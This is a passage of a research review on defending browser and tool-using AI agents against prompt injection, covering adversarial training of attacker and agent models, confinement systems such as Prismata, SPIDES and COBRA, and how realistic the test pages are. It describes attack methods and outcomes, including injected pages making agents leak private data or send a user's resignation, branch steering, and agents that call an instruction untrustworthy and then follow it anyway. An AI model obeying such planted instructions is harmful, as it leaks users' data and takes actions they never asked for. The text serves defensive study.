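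The team first measured how much the screenshot matters, using an untrained Gemma 3 27B as both attacker and agent on 125 MiniWoB++ tasks. The agent leaked private data in 24.1% of runs when the injection appeared only in the text, 34.4% when it appeared only in the screenshot, and 35.7% when it appeared in both. Task completion fell from 36.9% to about 16% in all three cases, so measuring completion alone would have missed the higher leak rate when the injection appeared in the screenshot.

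DMAST uses one set of weights for both the agent and the attacker, with different instructions for each, which halves the memory needed. During training, the current agent always plays against the current attacker. DMAST does not keep a collection of older attackers as ARLAS does.

DMAST adds a stage between imitation and the contest. It takes a step from a successful run on a clean page and has an attacker model alter the page. Another model, which is given both versions, then writes the reasoning for the original action. This reasoning may refer only to the parts of the page that matter to the task and must never mention the attack. The agent is trained to produce the same reasoning and action when given the attacked page.

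Liu and colleagues tested DMAST with Gemma 3 12B on 28 MiniWoB++ exercises kept out of training and on 100 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark of more realistic web tasks that require the agent to understand images. The untrained 27B model played the attacker throughout. The completion figures below count only runs in which the agent finished the task without leaking anything.

| Defence | MiniWoB++: attack success | MiniWoB++: completion | VisualWebArena: attack success | VisualWebArena: completion |
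|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 14.0% | 41.2% | 6.2% |
| Security instructions in the prompt | 7.4% | 15.3% | 8.2% | 3.1% |
| Training against a frozen attacker | 14.6% | 21.8% | 30.9% | 8.2% |
| DMAST | 10.8% | 25.7% | 21.4% | 10.2% |
| DMAST and security instructions | 4.5% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% |

DMAST beat the other training methods on both sets, but adding security instructions to the untrained model's prompt prevented more leaks than DMAST did. Liu and colleagues argue that the instructions made the agent too cautious to act, citing a fall in task completion to 3.1% on VisualWebArena. That drop is about three tasks out of a hundred, so it may be chance, as may DMAST's gain of about four. On MiniWoB++, with many more runs, the instructions didn't reduce completion. DMAST clearly made the agent more skilled there, since it completed far more tasks than with the instructions alone.

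The contest reduced attack success more than the stage before it, cutting the rate on VisualWebArena from 36.7% to 21.4%. Without the extra stage, the final agent did only slightly worse on MiniWoB++, with 11.2% attack success and 23.8% completion.

### Naming the attack instead of ignoring it

DMAST trains the agent to reason as if the attack weren't there. RETA, which He and colleagues developed for agents that call software tools, instead trains the agent to point out the attack in its reasoning. After each tool result, the agent writes out its reasoning before choosing its next action. During training, a judge model checks whether that reasoning identifies any text meant to redirect the agent, and whether the planned action follows from the user's request and doesn't depend on instructions in the retrieved text.

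The agent earns separate rewards for resisting the attacker's task, completing the user's task and reasoning well. Reasoning has less weight than the other two because an agent could otherwise gain overall by describing an attack correctly while carrying it out. Rewarding safety and task completion separately also avoids the problem in ARLAS, where a leak is penalised no more than a harmless failure.

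He and colleagues tested what the reasoning contributes by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on attacked examples with and without it. Fixed attacks of kinds not in the training data succeeded in 19.6% of runs without the reasoning and 4.2% with it. A genetic search, which evolves new injections from the ones that work best, succeeded in 40% of cases without the reasoning and 27.5% with it. Neither team compared RETA's reasoning with DMAST's, so it is unclear which is better.

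Checking actions against the request has its own drawback, because the request may not specify which action to take, such as which chair to click when the user wants the best-rated one. In some of the RETA failures that He and colleagues examined, the agent rejected information it needed and abandoned the user's task. In others, the agent wrote that an instruction was untrustworthy and then followed it anyway. The reward for reasoning didn't depend on whether each action matched the reasoning before it.

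### Keeping the attacker from repeating itself

Training against an attacker that learns answers the main objection only if the attacker keeps finding different attacks. An attacker rewarded only for success may instead repeat whatever works. When He et al. trained a Qwen3-4B agent on fixed attacks plus new ones from a learning attacker, the new attacks clustered around two templates. The agent got better at resisting attacks like those in its training, but the success rate of one family of unseen attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

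RETA therefore rewards its attacker for variety. A language model first describes the strategy behind each successful attack, for instance presenting the attacker's goal as an unfinished item on the agent's own task list. The software turns these descriptions into vectors and looks for a small set of building blocks that can reconstruct them. If $X$ holds the descriptions, $V$ the building blocks and $A$ the amount of each block in each description, it minimises

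$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert X - VA \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstructions, the second penalises using many blocks at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Near-duplicate strategies end up sharing the same blocks.

When the attacker writes a new injection, a judge scores how well the existing blocks explain its strategy, from $s = 1$ (not at all) to $s = 5$ (completely). The attacker's variety reward is $1 - (s-1)/4$. An injection whose strategy the blocks explain completely gets 0, even if its wording is new, and one they don't explain at all gets 1. Every fifty steps, the software adds the successful attacks with an $s$ of 1 or 2 and recalculates the blocks, so repeating those strategies later gets a smaller reward.

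Wang and colleagues measured variety in ARLAS differently, by the distance between vectors of the injections themselves, and found that it grew during training. He and colleagues object to this kind of measure because two injections can be worded similarly but redirect an agent in different ways, or be worded differently but use the same trick.

To test the variety reward, He and colleagues ran the attacker with and without it. They trained a fresh agent on the attacks from each of five phases, then tested each agent against an unfamiliar kind of attack. From the first phase to the last, attack success rose from 20% to 25% without the reward and fell from 50% to 20% with it. The trends are encouraging, but the run with the reward started from a much worse position, and the two ended only five percentage points apart.

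ARLAS trains an attacker and an agent against each other, whereas RETA trains the attacker first. RETA's attacker trains against a frozen, undefended model, and the agent then trains on the attacks that worked. The attacker is therefore never trained to get around the defence that its attacks helped to build.

He and colleagues trained on shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks and tested on AgentDojo's banking, travel, Slack and workspace tasks. They attacked each defence with six adaptive methods on 40 cases. The results for Qwen3-4B are below.

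| Defence | Attack success, adaptive | Attacked completion | Clean completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| PIGuard, a detector | 33.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% |
| Reminders around retrieved text | 16.3% | 65.0% | 60.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 12.5% | 69.2% | 64.9% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 55.8% | 60.8% |

RETA was the safest, with 7 successful attacks in 240 runs compared with 30 for Meta SecAlign, but Meta SecAlign completed more of the users' tasks. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were 9 and 12, which is too close to show that RETA was safer. Meta SecAlign, which was trained on fixed attacks, still did better than PIGuard on both models, so such training can help against adaptive attackers.

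RETA's protection also extended to two other collections of tool-using tasks. Fixed attacks succeeded in 9.1% of runs on one, compared with 16.2% for Meta SecAlign, and in 0.1% on the other, compared with 4.2% for Meta SecAlign.

### How much the contest contributes

*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) returned to co-training and examined how much it contributed to the final result. Its agents also call tools rather than browse. The attacker can plant several injections during one task, and it sees how the agent responded to each one before planting the next. In a test with up to three injections against the untrained agent, this feedback raised attack success from 29.6% to 38.8%.

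CoER gives the agent +1 for completing the task safely, −0.2 for failing safely and −1 for giving in to the attacker. An agent that can't finish the task therefore still has a reason to resist. Averaged over many runs, the reward equals

1.2 × safe completion − 0.8 × attack success − 0.2

with both rates written as fractions. Safe completion means finishing the user's task without the attacker also succeeding.

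CoER also has the attacker sometimes play earlier agents, whereas in ARLAS only the agent faces old opponents. The benefit was small: against an adaptive attacker, co-training produced 51.7% safe completion with no old opponents, 52.2% with old attackers for the agent alone, as in ARLAS, and 54.1% with old opponents for both sides. These figures come from one training run of each version. Wang and colleagues considered the collection of old attackers critical to ARLAS, but Zhang and colleagues found little gain from it in their own setting.

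After the contest, CoER trains the agent by imitation again. Two stronger models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, carry out tasks while the trained attackers try to mislead them. The software keeps the runs in which the models finished the task and resisted the attack, and the agent learns from 5,760 demonstrations, including some with no attack. The results for Qwen3.5-9B depend heavily on the attacker.

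| Training | Attack success, CoER's attacker | Safe completion | Attack success, GPT-5.4 | Safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 39.6% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Co-training | 25.8% | 54.8% | 15.8% | 70.4% |
| Co-training and demonstrations | 0.2% | 76.2% | 14.1% | 77.1% |

The left half of the table uses an attacker from CoER's own training, and the demonstrations produced most of the improvement against it. The right half uses GPT-5.4 as the attacker on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark that shares some tasks and tools with the training but has different attack goals. Against this attacker, co-training produced most of the improvement, and the demonstrations reduced attack success by less than two percentage points. The 0.2% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well the agent would resist an attacker from outside its training.

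The demonstrations did help against fixed attacks from outside the project. On the harder version of the InjecAgent benchmark, attack success was 22.7% without training, 17.4% after co-training and 2.0% after the demonstrations.

Another experiment, again using CoER's attacker, separates the effects of co-training and demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues trained the original agent, without co-training, on demonstrations made under fixed attacks. This reduced attack success to 15.0%, lower than co-training alone achieved. Using demonstrations made under the learned attackers reduced it to 6.0%, and also starting from the co-trained agent reduced it to 0.25%. The learned attackers therefore helped even an agent that was never co-trained with them, because they led to better demonstrations.

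Part of the gain must come from copying models that were already hard to fool. The same attacker succeeded in only 0.4% of cases against GLM-5.2, which supplied about four-fifths of the demonstrations, and in 0.8% against GPT-5.4, which had no part in the training. CoER brought a much smaller model close to this level, while its overall clean completion rose slightly from 77.9% to 80.5%. The agent did get worse at some kinds of task. In a separate test, it completed 15 of 16 banking tasks before training and 11 afterwards.

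### Training an agent already in use

OpenAI applies the same idea to the agent in Atlas. It trained an attacker by reinforcement learning. The attacker sends a draft injection to a simulator, receives a record of how the agent would reason and act, and revises the draft several times before settling on a final version. Outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses first. In one case, the agent was supposed to write an out-of-office reply, but a planted email caused it to send the user's resignation to their chief executive.

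OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently work, and it has released one to all Atlas users. GPT-Red, a later system, also trains an attacker to supply material for defence. OpenAI gives no attack success rates for Atlas, so outsiders can't tell how much each update helps. Retraining makes it less important to anticipate every attack at the start, but the agent remains exposed to a new attack until somebody finds it and trains the agent against it.

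Most known attacks on ChatGPT try to extract secrets from a conversation, and OpenAI reports that they usually fail because safety training leads the model to refuse. The company still doesn't expect training to be enough. It recommends designing agents on the assumption that some manipulation will succeed, and limiting the harm a deceived agent can do.

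## The case for limiting what the agent sees and can do

Confinement starts from OpenAI's advice to assume that some manipulation will succeed. A detector has to recognise an attack and a trained agent has to resist it, so either may fail against a new attack. Supporters of confinement would rather limit the damage in advance. An agent comparing chairs has no reason to change the account's email address or message other customers. If the software around the agent blocks those actions during this task, the agent can't perform them, however persuasive a planted review is.

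Google (2026) makes a similar argument in its Chrome guidance for developers whose agents use WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools directly to agents. Language models respond probabilistically, so Google considers it impossible to guarantee safety inside the model. It recommends deterministic guardrails, which behave the same way every time, such as capping how much outside text the agent accepts, restricting the agent to sites relevant to the task, and asking the user to confirm actions. Google also recommends detectors and critics, but classes them as probabilistic.

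*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the harsher assumption that once untrusted content reaches a model, the attacker chooses what the model outputs. A defence that is safe even then doesn't need testing against each new wording, because no wording could give the attacker more control. This is the strongest argument for confinement, which makes unseen attackers much less of a problem if the limits are in the right places.

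### The rule that keeps websites apart

Browsers already confine websites in this way. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port in a web address, and roughly corresponds to one website. Under the same-origin policy, code from one origin can't read or change another origin's pages. A malicious site open in one tab therefore can't read the bank account open in the next.

An agent can undo the protection of the same-origin policy because it reads content from different sites and acts with the user's access. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. Four of them (ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet) read content from other sites embedded in the current page. The agents in Brave, Edge and Firefox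 did not, although Edge's agent freely read other open tabs.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated data theft between sites on Atlas. The other three agents that read embedded content had the access such an attack needs, but their models refused to follow instructions on the page. In these browsers, the barrier between sites depends entirely on the model's resistance to injections. Firefox's barrier doesn't depend on the model, because the browser gives the model only the outer page's text, and only when the user asks for a summary. However, Firefox's agent also can't fill in a form.

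This study gives better evidence of what the agents could reach than of how easily an injection would hijack them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested whether an agent would follow a page's instructions by having the user ask it to follow them. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include a complete injection attack.

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (Trail of Bits, 2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents SOPGuard, a system that does this. SOPGuard records which site each piece of text came from and asks the user before the agent writes that text into a different site. In the paper's tests, it eliminated unauthorised transfers between sites with no measurable loss of completed tasks.

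But many attacks never cross that boundary. Zverev and colleagues point out that an injection could make an agent post private account details in a public comment on the same site. Some legitimate tasks also have to cross the boundary, such as copying laptop specifications from several shops into a notes app. When Zverev and colleagues let the attacker control the model's output, 53% to 73% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. In the chair example, the planted review and the "buy" button belong to the same shop, so a useful limit has to separate parts of a single page.

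### How Prismata divides a page

Site owners know which parts of their pages strangers wrote, but few label those parts for agents. Villa, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to work out the labels automatically in *Prismata*. A model has to read the page to label it, and the page may contain an injection aimed at that model, so Prismata shows the model very little of the page at a time.

A web page is a tree of nested elements. The path to a "buy" button might run from the whole page through the main column and the product panel. Customer reviews are usually on a different branch. Prismata uses this structure in four steps each time the agent looks at a page.

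1. **Check each control.** For every button, link and form field, a language model receives the user's task and the path to that control, and nothing else from the page. It decides whether the task requires the control. A review on another branch can't influence this decision because the model never receives it.
2. **Label where content came from.** Another check works down each path from the top, labelling content as the site developer's, a user's, a marketplace seller's or an outside party's, such as an advertiser's. The model sees an element and those above it, but not those below or beside it. Prismata fixes each label before revealing the next layer.
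3. **Pass lower trust downwards.** No element can have more trust than the one containing it. If a heading or a developer's class name indicates that reviews follow, everything beneath gets the lower label without the model having to read it.
4. **Remove or restrict.** A model that sees only the task decides which kinds of content it requires. Ordinary code removes the rest, makes the remaining untrusted content read-only, and blocks any action on a control that the agent may not use.

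Each control gets the stricter of the two permissions from steps 1 and 2:

$$\text{permission} = \min(\text{permission}_{\text{task}}, \text{permission}_{\text{origin}})$$

Suppose the user wants the best-reviewed chair and a planted review tells the agent to change the account's email address. The agent needs the reviews, so Prismata leaves them readable. The agent may still try to follow the planted instruction, but Prismata has disabled the account settings because the task doesn't require them. If the user had asked for a particular chair, Prismata could have removed the reviews.

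An attacker can influence both permissions only if the injection is on the path to the control they want the agent to use and nothing above the injection shows that a stranger wrote it. Even then, the damage is limited to controls on that path.

### How often real pages fit the design

Villa and colleagues checked how common that weak spot is. They took one page from each of 2,832 popular domains in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and an equal number from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. One language model identified content that the site's developer hadn't written, and another looked for a warning cue above it.

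Of the 90,408 pieces of untrusted content found, only 1,086 (1.2%) had anything beneath them that an agent could click or fill in. A cue came first in all but 94 of those cases, leaving 0.10% of the total exposed.

Villa and colleagues reduce this figure from 0.10% to 0.017% by excluding ordinary links. They argue that following a link within a well-built site changes nothing, and that links to other sites are outside the problem they address. But in their attack tests they count a click on a malicious link as a successful attack, so 0.10% is the fairer figure.

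Attackers choose where to post, so neither percentage is their chance of success. If the 94 exposed cases were all on different pages, they would affect about 1.7% of the pages sampled. The count also depends on language models to recognise both the untrusted content and the cues. The count is good evidence that the structure Prismata needs is common on real sites, but it doesn't show that Prismata labels those sites correctly.

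### Results on WebArena

Villa and colleagues then ran an agent using GPT-5.4-mini on WebArena's copied sites, with and without Prismata. They used three kinds of pop-up. One offered a false shortcut, another claimed the task was finished, and the third told the agent to ignore its instructions. They counted an attack as successful if the agent interacted with the malicious content. The figures are averages over three runs.

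| Condition | Attack success, without → with Prismata | Tasks completed, without → with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 29.9% → 26.6% |
| False shortcut | 63.9% → 2.1% | 11.2% → 24.4% |
| False completion | 92.5% → 0% | 2.3% → 24.8% |
| Disregard instructions | 100% → 0% | 0% → 19.9% |

Prismata stopped nearly all the attacks and restored most of the agent's ability to work during them. Without an attack, it lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Labelling also raised the cost of running the models by 47% on a set of 20 tasks, even though Prismata reused labels where a site repeated its layout.

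A little of the protection comes from the agent itself. Prismata removed or restricted the injection in about 93% of cases on average, yet attacks succeeded in only 0.7%. In most of the remaining 7% or so, the agent had access to the malicious content but didn't act on it. A more persuasive pop-up might have succeeded more often in those cases.

Adaptive versions of the same three pop-ups succeeded in 65% to 100% of runs without Prismata and in none with it. These tests used only 20 tasks per attack, so the true success rate of any one attack could plausibly be as high as about 14%. They also covered only pop-ups, which are among the easier kinds of content to label as coming from outside. On WASP, only one of 42 attacks in the end-to-end test succeeded without Prismata, so Prismata's perfect score there is weak evidence that it works.

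### Which part still has to generalise

Prismata can block an action even when the injection behind it is completely new, because it doesn't look for the wording of known attacks. But its enforcement code is only as good as the labels it receives from language models. In effect, these models have to generalise to new pages and tasks instead of new attacks, by recognising who wrote each part of a page and which controls a task requires.

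This is probably an easier problem, because attackers keep inventing new wording while developers have reasons to keep their pages orderly. Villa and colleagues note that accessibility standards and search engines encourage clear headings and meaningful structure. The labelling models would have less information to use on a site with uninformative class names and few headings.

To check the labels, Villa and colleagues had an expert annotate 20 pages from five WebArena sites, which took about an hour per page. The expert would have kept 98.7% of the elements that GPT-5.4-nano's labels left available to the agent. At that rate, a page with 200 available elements would include two or three that the expert would have withheld. The labels also withheld about 17% of the elements the expert would have kept, which helps to explain why confinement can reduce the number of tasks completed. Villa and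 colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong label on an important control could let an attack through. None of the 20 pages contained an attack, and all came from the copied sites used in the main tests.

Page structure may be enough to identify untrusted content on other sites too. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* presents a system that replaces such content with placeholders. In one version, software removes the content from the page's code, and a language model then infers the boundaries of the untrusted parts from the code that remains. Its labels agreed closely with human ones on Booking, Reddit and GitLab, though three large sites are a small sample of the web.

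Both systems assume an honest site owner, since a dishonest one could build a page whose structure makes malicious content look trustworthy. Prismata handles only text, so an agent that reads screenshots would need the same restrictions applied to the image.

### Asking site owners for the labels

SPIDES relies on site owners, rather than a language model, to label content on the sites the user trusts. One label records whether the owner vouches for a piece of content, and another lists the sites allowed to receive it. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted.

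The agent sees placeholders instead of untrusted or private content. It can send the hidden text to a second model that has no tools, and the answer comes back as another placeholder. It can also ask to see the text, but after reading a review, for example, it needs the user's approval for any click on a trusted site, because the review might have influenced its choice. It also needs approval to send private data to a site that isn't on the list of sites approved for that data.

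Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites that they built and labelled, with 56 tasks and 56 attacks. No attack succeeded, even when the software replaced the model's chosen action with the attacker's. This follows from the design if the labels are correct and the user rejects unsafe requests. When there was no attack, SPIDES lowered task completion from about 91% to 86% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from about 88% to 77% with GPT-5.6 Terra. It raised completion from about 58% to 67% with Claude Opus 5.5, partly because hiding passwords and phishing messages from the agent prevented some refusals.

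These results depend on a simulated user who always judged requests correctly and had to approve an average of 1.8 requests per completed task. Real users are less reliable. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research showing that people often miss browser warnings and become careless when they see too many. The larger obstacle is that site owners would have to add and maintain the labels. Hand-labelling GitLab, Booking and Reddit for Untrusted Content Masking took 15 to 30 rules per site, so the work may be modest for a large company. But an agent also visits many smaller sites.

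### Attacks that stay within the limits

An attacker can sometimes succeed without making the agent do anything forbidden. If the user wants the best-reviewed chair, fake reviews can steer the agent to the wrong one through actions that the task requires. Villa and colleagues don't aim to stop such attacks with Prismata. The invented bicycle listings that fooled WARD would also be a problem for this kind of defence, because a task that asks for listings gives the agent a reason to read them.

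Web content can still manipulate an agent whose plan is fixed before it sees any page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes an agent of this kind, whose plan includes branches for the different situations it might meet. An injection can't add a step to the plan, but misleading content can send the agent down a harmful branch already in it, an attack called branch steering.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, found that branch steering succeeded in 89.5% of cases against an agent with a fixed plan, compared with 94.4% against an ordinary agent. Their system, COBRA, also fixes in advance which sites, operations and values each branch permits. A branch that approves a loan might allow only the loan number the user gave. COBRA reduced attack success to zero and kept 97% of the fixed-plan agent's completion rate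 on tasks without attacks.

COBRA needs a description of each site's operations to set limits this precise. Without one, it can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. Zingrillo and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks a limit in force at that point, so their figure of zero successful attacks doesn't cover bad choices that the limits allow. An agent limited to buying one office chair for under €200 can't empty the user's bank account, but a page of false ratings can still lead it to buy a bad chair.

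## Do results on synthetic pages carry over to real websites?

Nearly every result so far comes from pages that researchers built, copied or altered. Public web pages are longer and messier, they change without warning, and attackers plant injections in them for their own purposes. A test can be realistic in its pages, its attacks, or both. WARD's developers put invented injections into recorded real pages, while *BrowseSafe++* puts injections found on real websites into rewritten pages.

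### From toy pages to live sites

The table lists the test settings from least to most realistic.

| Setting | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Toy pages | MiniWoB++ | Long pages, menus, advertising and other people's posts |
| Pages predicted by a world model | AdvSim2Real | A real site's own rules, since the model may predict a page the site would never produce |
| Recorded real pages with inserted attacks | EIA, most of WARD's training pages | The site's response to the agent's actions, and often anything behind a login |
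| Working copies of sites | WebArena, WASP, VPI-Bench | Cookie notices, delays, redesigns and new posts from strangers |
| Live sites | No controlled tests of defences | Nothing, but tests are hard to repeat and could harm other people |

Even a working copy of a website is much tidier than the original. *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of browsing skill, calls environments like WebArena "sterile" because they lack pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays. It adds all three to generated sites that use images, product details and news text from live ones. *SecureWebArena* (2025), a security benchmark, acknowledges that its own simulated sites lack real-time updates and slow responses.

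These omissions could make a defence look more effective than it is. Cookie notices on real sites look much like the pop-ups that many tests use as attacks. On a copied site where every pop-up is an attack, a detector could score well by flagging all of them, but it could then interrupt users constantly on real sites. Changing layouts matter more for confinement, which relies on a page's structure to work out who wrote what. Prismata's developers partly addressed this by checking the structure of pages from thousands of popular sites.

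Recordings have a different weakness in that they can't respond to a new action. Zhang and colleagues recorded runs without any defence on pages covering ten websites, then tested detectors by replaying the runs and cutting each one off at the first alarm. This shows whether an alarm would have come in time, but not whether the agent would have recovered and finished the user's task.

### How AdvSim2Real trains on predicted pages

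Working sites also limit training, because somebody has to build one for each new kind of task. Hashmi and colleagues avoid this by training inside a world model called WebWorld-14B, which predicts pages as text outlines. It can generate pages for any task and include a notice that an attacker has requested. The team froze the world model so that every version of the agent was trained and tested in the same simulated web. Another frozen model judges whether each run completed the task.

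Three models learn, all starting from the small open model Qwen3.5-4B. One writes tasks, one attacks, and one is the web agent.

The first stage involves no attacks. The task writer proposes a goal and a starting page, and the agent attempts the task several times. If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the task writer earns

$$q = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for proposing many similar tasks. A task that the agent solves in three of six attempts is worth 1, one that it solves in five of six is worth a third, and one that it always solves is worth nothing. Tasks that it never solves also earn nothing. As in ARLAS, a task teaches the agent nothing when all its attempts end the same way, which happened with 178 of 300 tasks in one recorded update. The reward pushes the task writer towards tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, and these get harder as the agent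 improves.

In the second stage the task writer stops learning and the attacker starts. The software takes tasks that the agent solves at least half the time and saves several runs of each without an attack. The attacker then proposes one injection and the step at which it should appear. The software replays each saved run up to that step, the world model adds the injection to the next page, and the agent continues from there. The attacker's reward is

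$$R = \frac{\text{successful runs that now fail}}{\text{successful runs}} - \text{repetition penalty}$$

Suppose the agent succeeded in four of six saved runs, and three of those four fail once the injection appears. The attacker scores 0.75 before any penalty. The two runs that had already failed don't count, so the attacker gets no credit for the agent's ordinary mistakes. Hashmi and colleagues call each change from success to failure a success flip. Some flips still happen by chance, because two runs of the same task can differ. In the final tests, the agent failed without an attack and succeeded with one in 5.5% of paired runs.

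The agent then trains on a mix of roughly half new attacks, a quarter old attacks and a quarter attack-free tasks. Each stage lasts three rounds.

### Skill or resistance?

The test has 150 form-filling tasks, such as applying a returns policy to a customer's record or finding the cheapest item that meets every requirement. Each page has two fields the agent must leave alone and two buttons it must not press. In one example, an injected notice tells the agent to press one of those buttons, which resets the form. The untrained agent presses it and fails, while the trained agent ignores the notice and completes the task.

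The table gives the share of tasks completed. "Learned attackers" are the three versions of the attacker saved during training. Kimi-K3, a frontier model, is the unseen attacker.

| Agent | World model, no attack | World model, learned attackers | World model, Kimi-K3 | Real browser, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 74.89% | 48.07% | 23.00% | 25.56% |
| After task training | 79.33% | 54.34% | Not tested | 44.44% |
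| After attack training as well | 81.33% | 57.48% | 30.72% | Not tested |

Task completion under attack rose by an average of 9.41 percentage points against the learned attackers, but two-thirds of that gain (6.27 points) came from task training, before the agent had trained on any injections. A more skilled agent finishes more tasks under attack partly because it finishes more tasks overall. Attack training added the other 3.14 points on average, and most of that gain came from the oldest attacker, with completion rising 5.78 points against the first version and 1.11 against the last. The average after task training also varied by about three points between repeated runs, so the contribution of attack training is uncertain.

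Another experiment suggests that attack training matters more. Hashmi and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained an agent only on attacks. It completed 57.04% of tasks under attack, almost as many as the agent that went through both stages. Without an attack it completed 76.67%, fewer than the agent with task training alone, yet it did better than that agent under attack, as one would expect if attack training teaches some real resistance. Both differences between these two agents are under three points, and the agents didn't receive equal amounts of training, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The effects of the two stages clearly overlap, since either stage alone produces most of the gain under attack.

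Kimi-K3 was a much stronger opponent. Like the learned attackers, it could see the page and the agent's next action, and could choose when to make its one injection per run. It requested an injection in at least 95% of runs, compared with 67% to 81% for the learned attackers. Training raised the agent's completion rate by 7.72 points, which is good evidence that it also helps against attackers the agent didn't train with. But the attack still lowered the trained agent's completion rate by about 50 points.

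The source of that gain is also unclear, because Hashmi and colleagues never tested an agent with only task training against Kimi-K3. Some of the improvement came from getting stuck less often. The untrained agent used up its twelve actions without reporting back to the user in 28% of runs, compared with 14% to 15% for the attack-trained versions. This drop could come from resistance to the injection or from better form-filling.

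### What the real browser showed

Hashmi and colleagues then turned the 150 test pages into HTML and ran the untrained and task-trained agents on them in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome. Ordinary code, instead of a model, now judged each submitted form. The success rate rose from 25.56% to 44.44% over the three rounds of task training.

Skill learned on predicted pages carries over to a real browser, but the size of the improvement differed. Task training added 4.4 points in the world model and 18.9 in the browser, though success rates were far lower in the browser. On tasks that asked for the cheapest option meeting every requirement, the judge accepted 40% to 58% of runs in the world model, while none of these agents submitted a correct form in the browser. The judge sometimes approved wrong arithmetic, and the world model could display values that the agent had never entered.

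The most important gap is in the bottom right of the table. Hashmi and colleagues didn't run any attack-trained agent in the browser or attack any agent there. They showed that skill transfers to the browser, but not that resistance to attacks does, and they say their results don't certify transfer to browser execution or unseen websites. Testing agents under attack in a browser is feasible, since DMAST already inserts an attacker's HTML into pages that a browser displays.

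That test would be useful because a simulator can produce failures that a real site wouldn't. In 13.4% of the success flips, the agent took the same actions with and without the attack, and only its final message differed. In one kind of case, an injected warning led the world model to predict that the site had blocked the form, and the agent reported this to the user. On a real site, a warning posted by a stranger wouldn't stop the form from going through. An agent may therefore be learning to cope with simulator failures while missing the ones that only real sites produce.

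Even the browser test used short, artificial forms. Their outlines were 18 to 46 lines long and had none of the advertising, menus and reviews that surround a form on most shopping sites.

### How realistic clutter affects detectors

In *BrowseSafe* (2025), Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues at Purdue University and Perplexity tried to build test pages with the clutter of real websites. To design the pages' structure, they sampled 100,000 anonymised results from the activity of Perplexity's browser agent, which has millions of users. They then took text from real websites, removed identifying details, and wrapped it in eight styles of HTML.

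Next the team added distractors, which are harmless elements that resemble places where attackers hide text. Real pages have many of these, such as programmers' comments, hidden form fields that carry security codes, and invisible text for screen readers. The team added them to both harmful and harmless pages, so a detector couldn't succeed by treating hidden text as proof of an attack. Finally, they added injections to half the pages, either by placing them in hidden parts of the code or by having a language model rewrite a visible passage to include one. The full set has 14,719 pages.

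Across more than twenty detector configurations, mean balanced accuracy was about 90% on test pages without distractors and 81% on pages with three. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless pages that a detector correctly passes. Adding more distractors, up to twelve, made little difference. Only 44 test pages had no distractors, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it suggests that tests on pages without distractors overstate how well detectors work.

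The position of the injection affected detection more than its wording did. Mean balanced accuracy was about 91% for injections in comments or hidden form fields, but about 75% for those in a visible paragraph. By wording, it was 85% for open commands and 75% for text that read like ordinary page content. PromptGuard-2, a small Meta detector built to screen prompts and other text, caught only about a fifth of the injections in these long pages. The team's own detector, trained on pages from the same collection, caught 84%.

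They also retrained their detector with some kinds of page held back. Its usual F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and runs from 0 to 1, was 0.905. It scored 0.935 on websites missing from the training data, 0.863 on new types of attack and 0.788 on injections in new positions. The team had generated the code for all the pages in the same eight styles, so the unfamiliar websites, which apparently gave the detector no trouble, differed from the training sites more in text than in structure.

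*BrowseSafe++* made the attacks realistic too. Between September 2025 and September 2026, its developers collected about 1.15 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read and a detector or a list of suspicious phrases had flagged. After removing duplicates, they asked three language models to vote twice each on whether a page contained an injection. Only 5.3% of the pages received at least four of six votes for an injection. The rest show that automatic filters can mistake a lot of ordinary web text for attacks.

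The developers then replaced private and identifying material on the pages, left the injections unchanged, and made a copy of each page without the injection. GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score among models given only a prompt, raised false alarms on 14% to 15% of these harmless copies. Claude Opus 5.5 did so on 4% to 5%, but its published accuracy implies that it missed about a fifth of the injections in the HTML version. A small detector trained on pages from the collection did better, with a false alarm rate of 1.35% on HTML and recall of about 98%. However, its test injections came from the same collection as its training injections, and that collection could not include any attack that both the original detector and the phrase list had missed.

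### What injections on the public web look like

The broadest count of injections on real websites comes from Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the matches partly by hand. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Those pages belonged to only 285 of the 24.8 million hosts in the sample.

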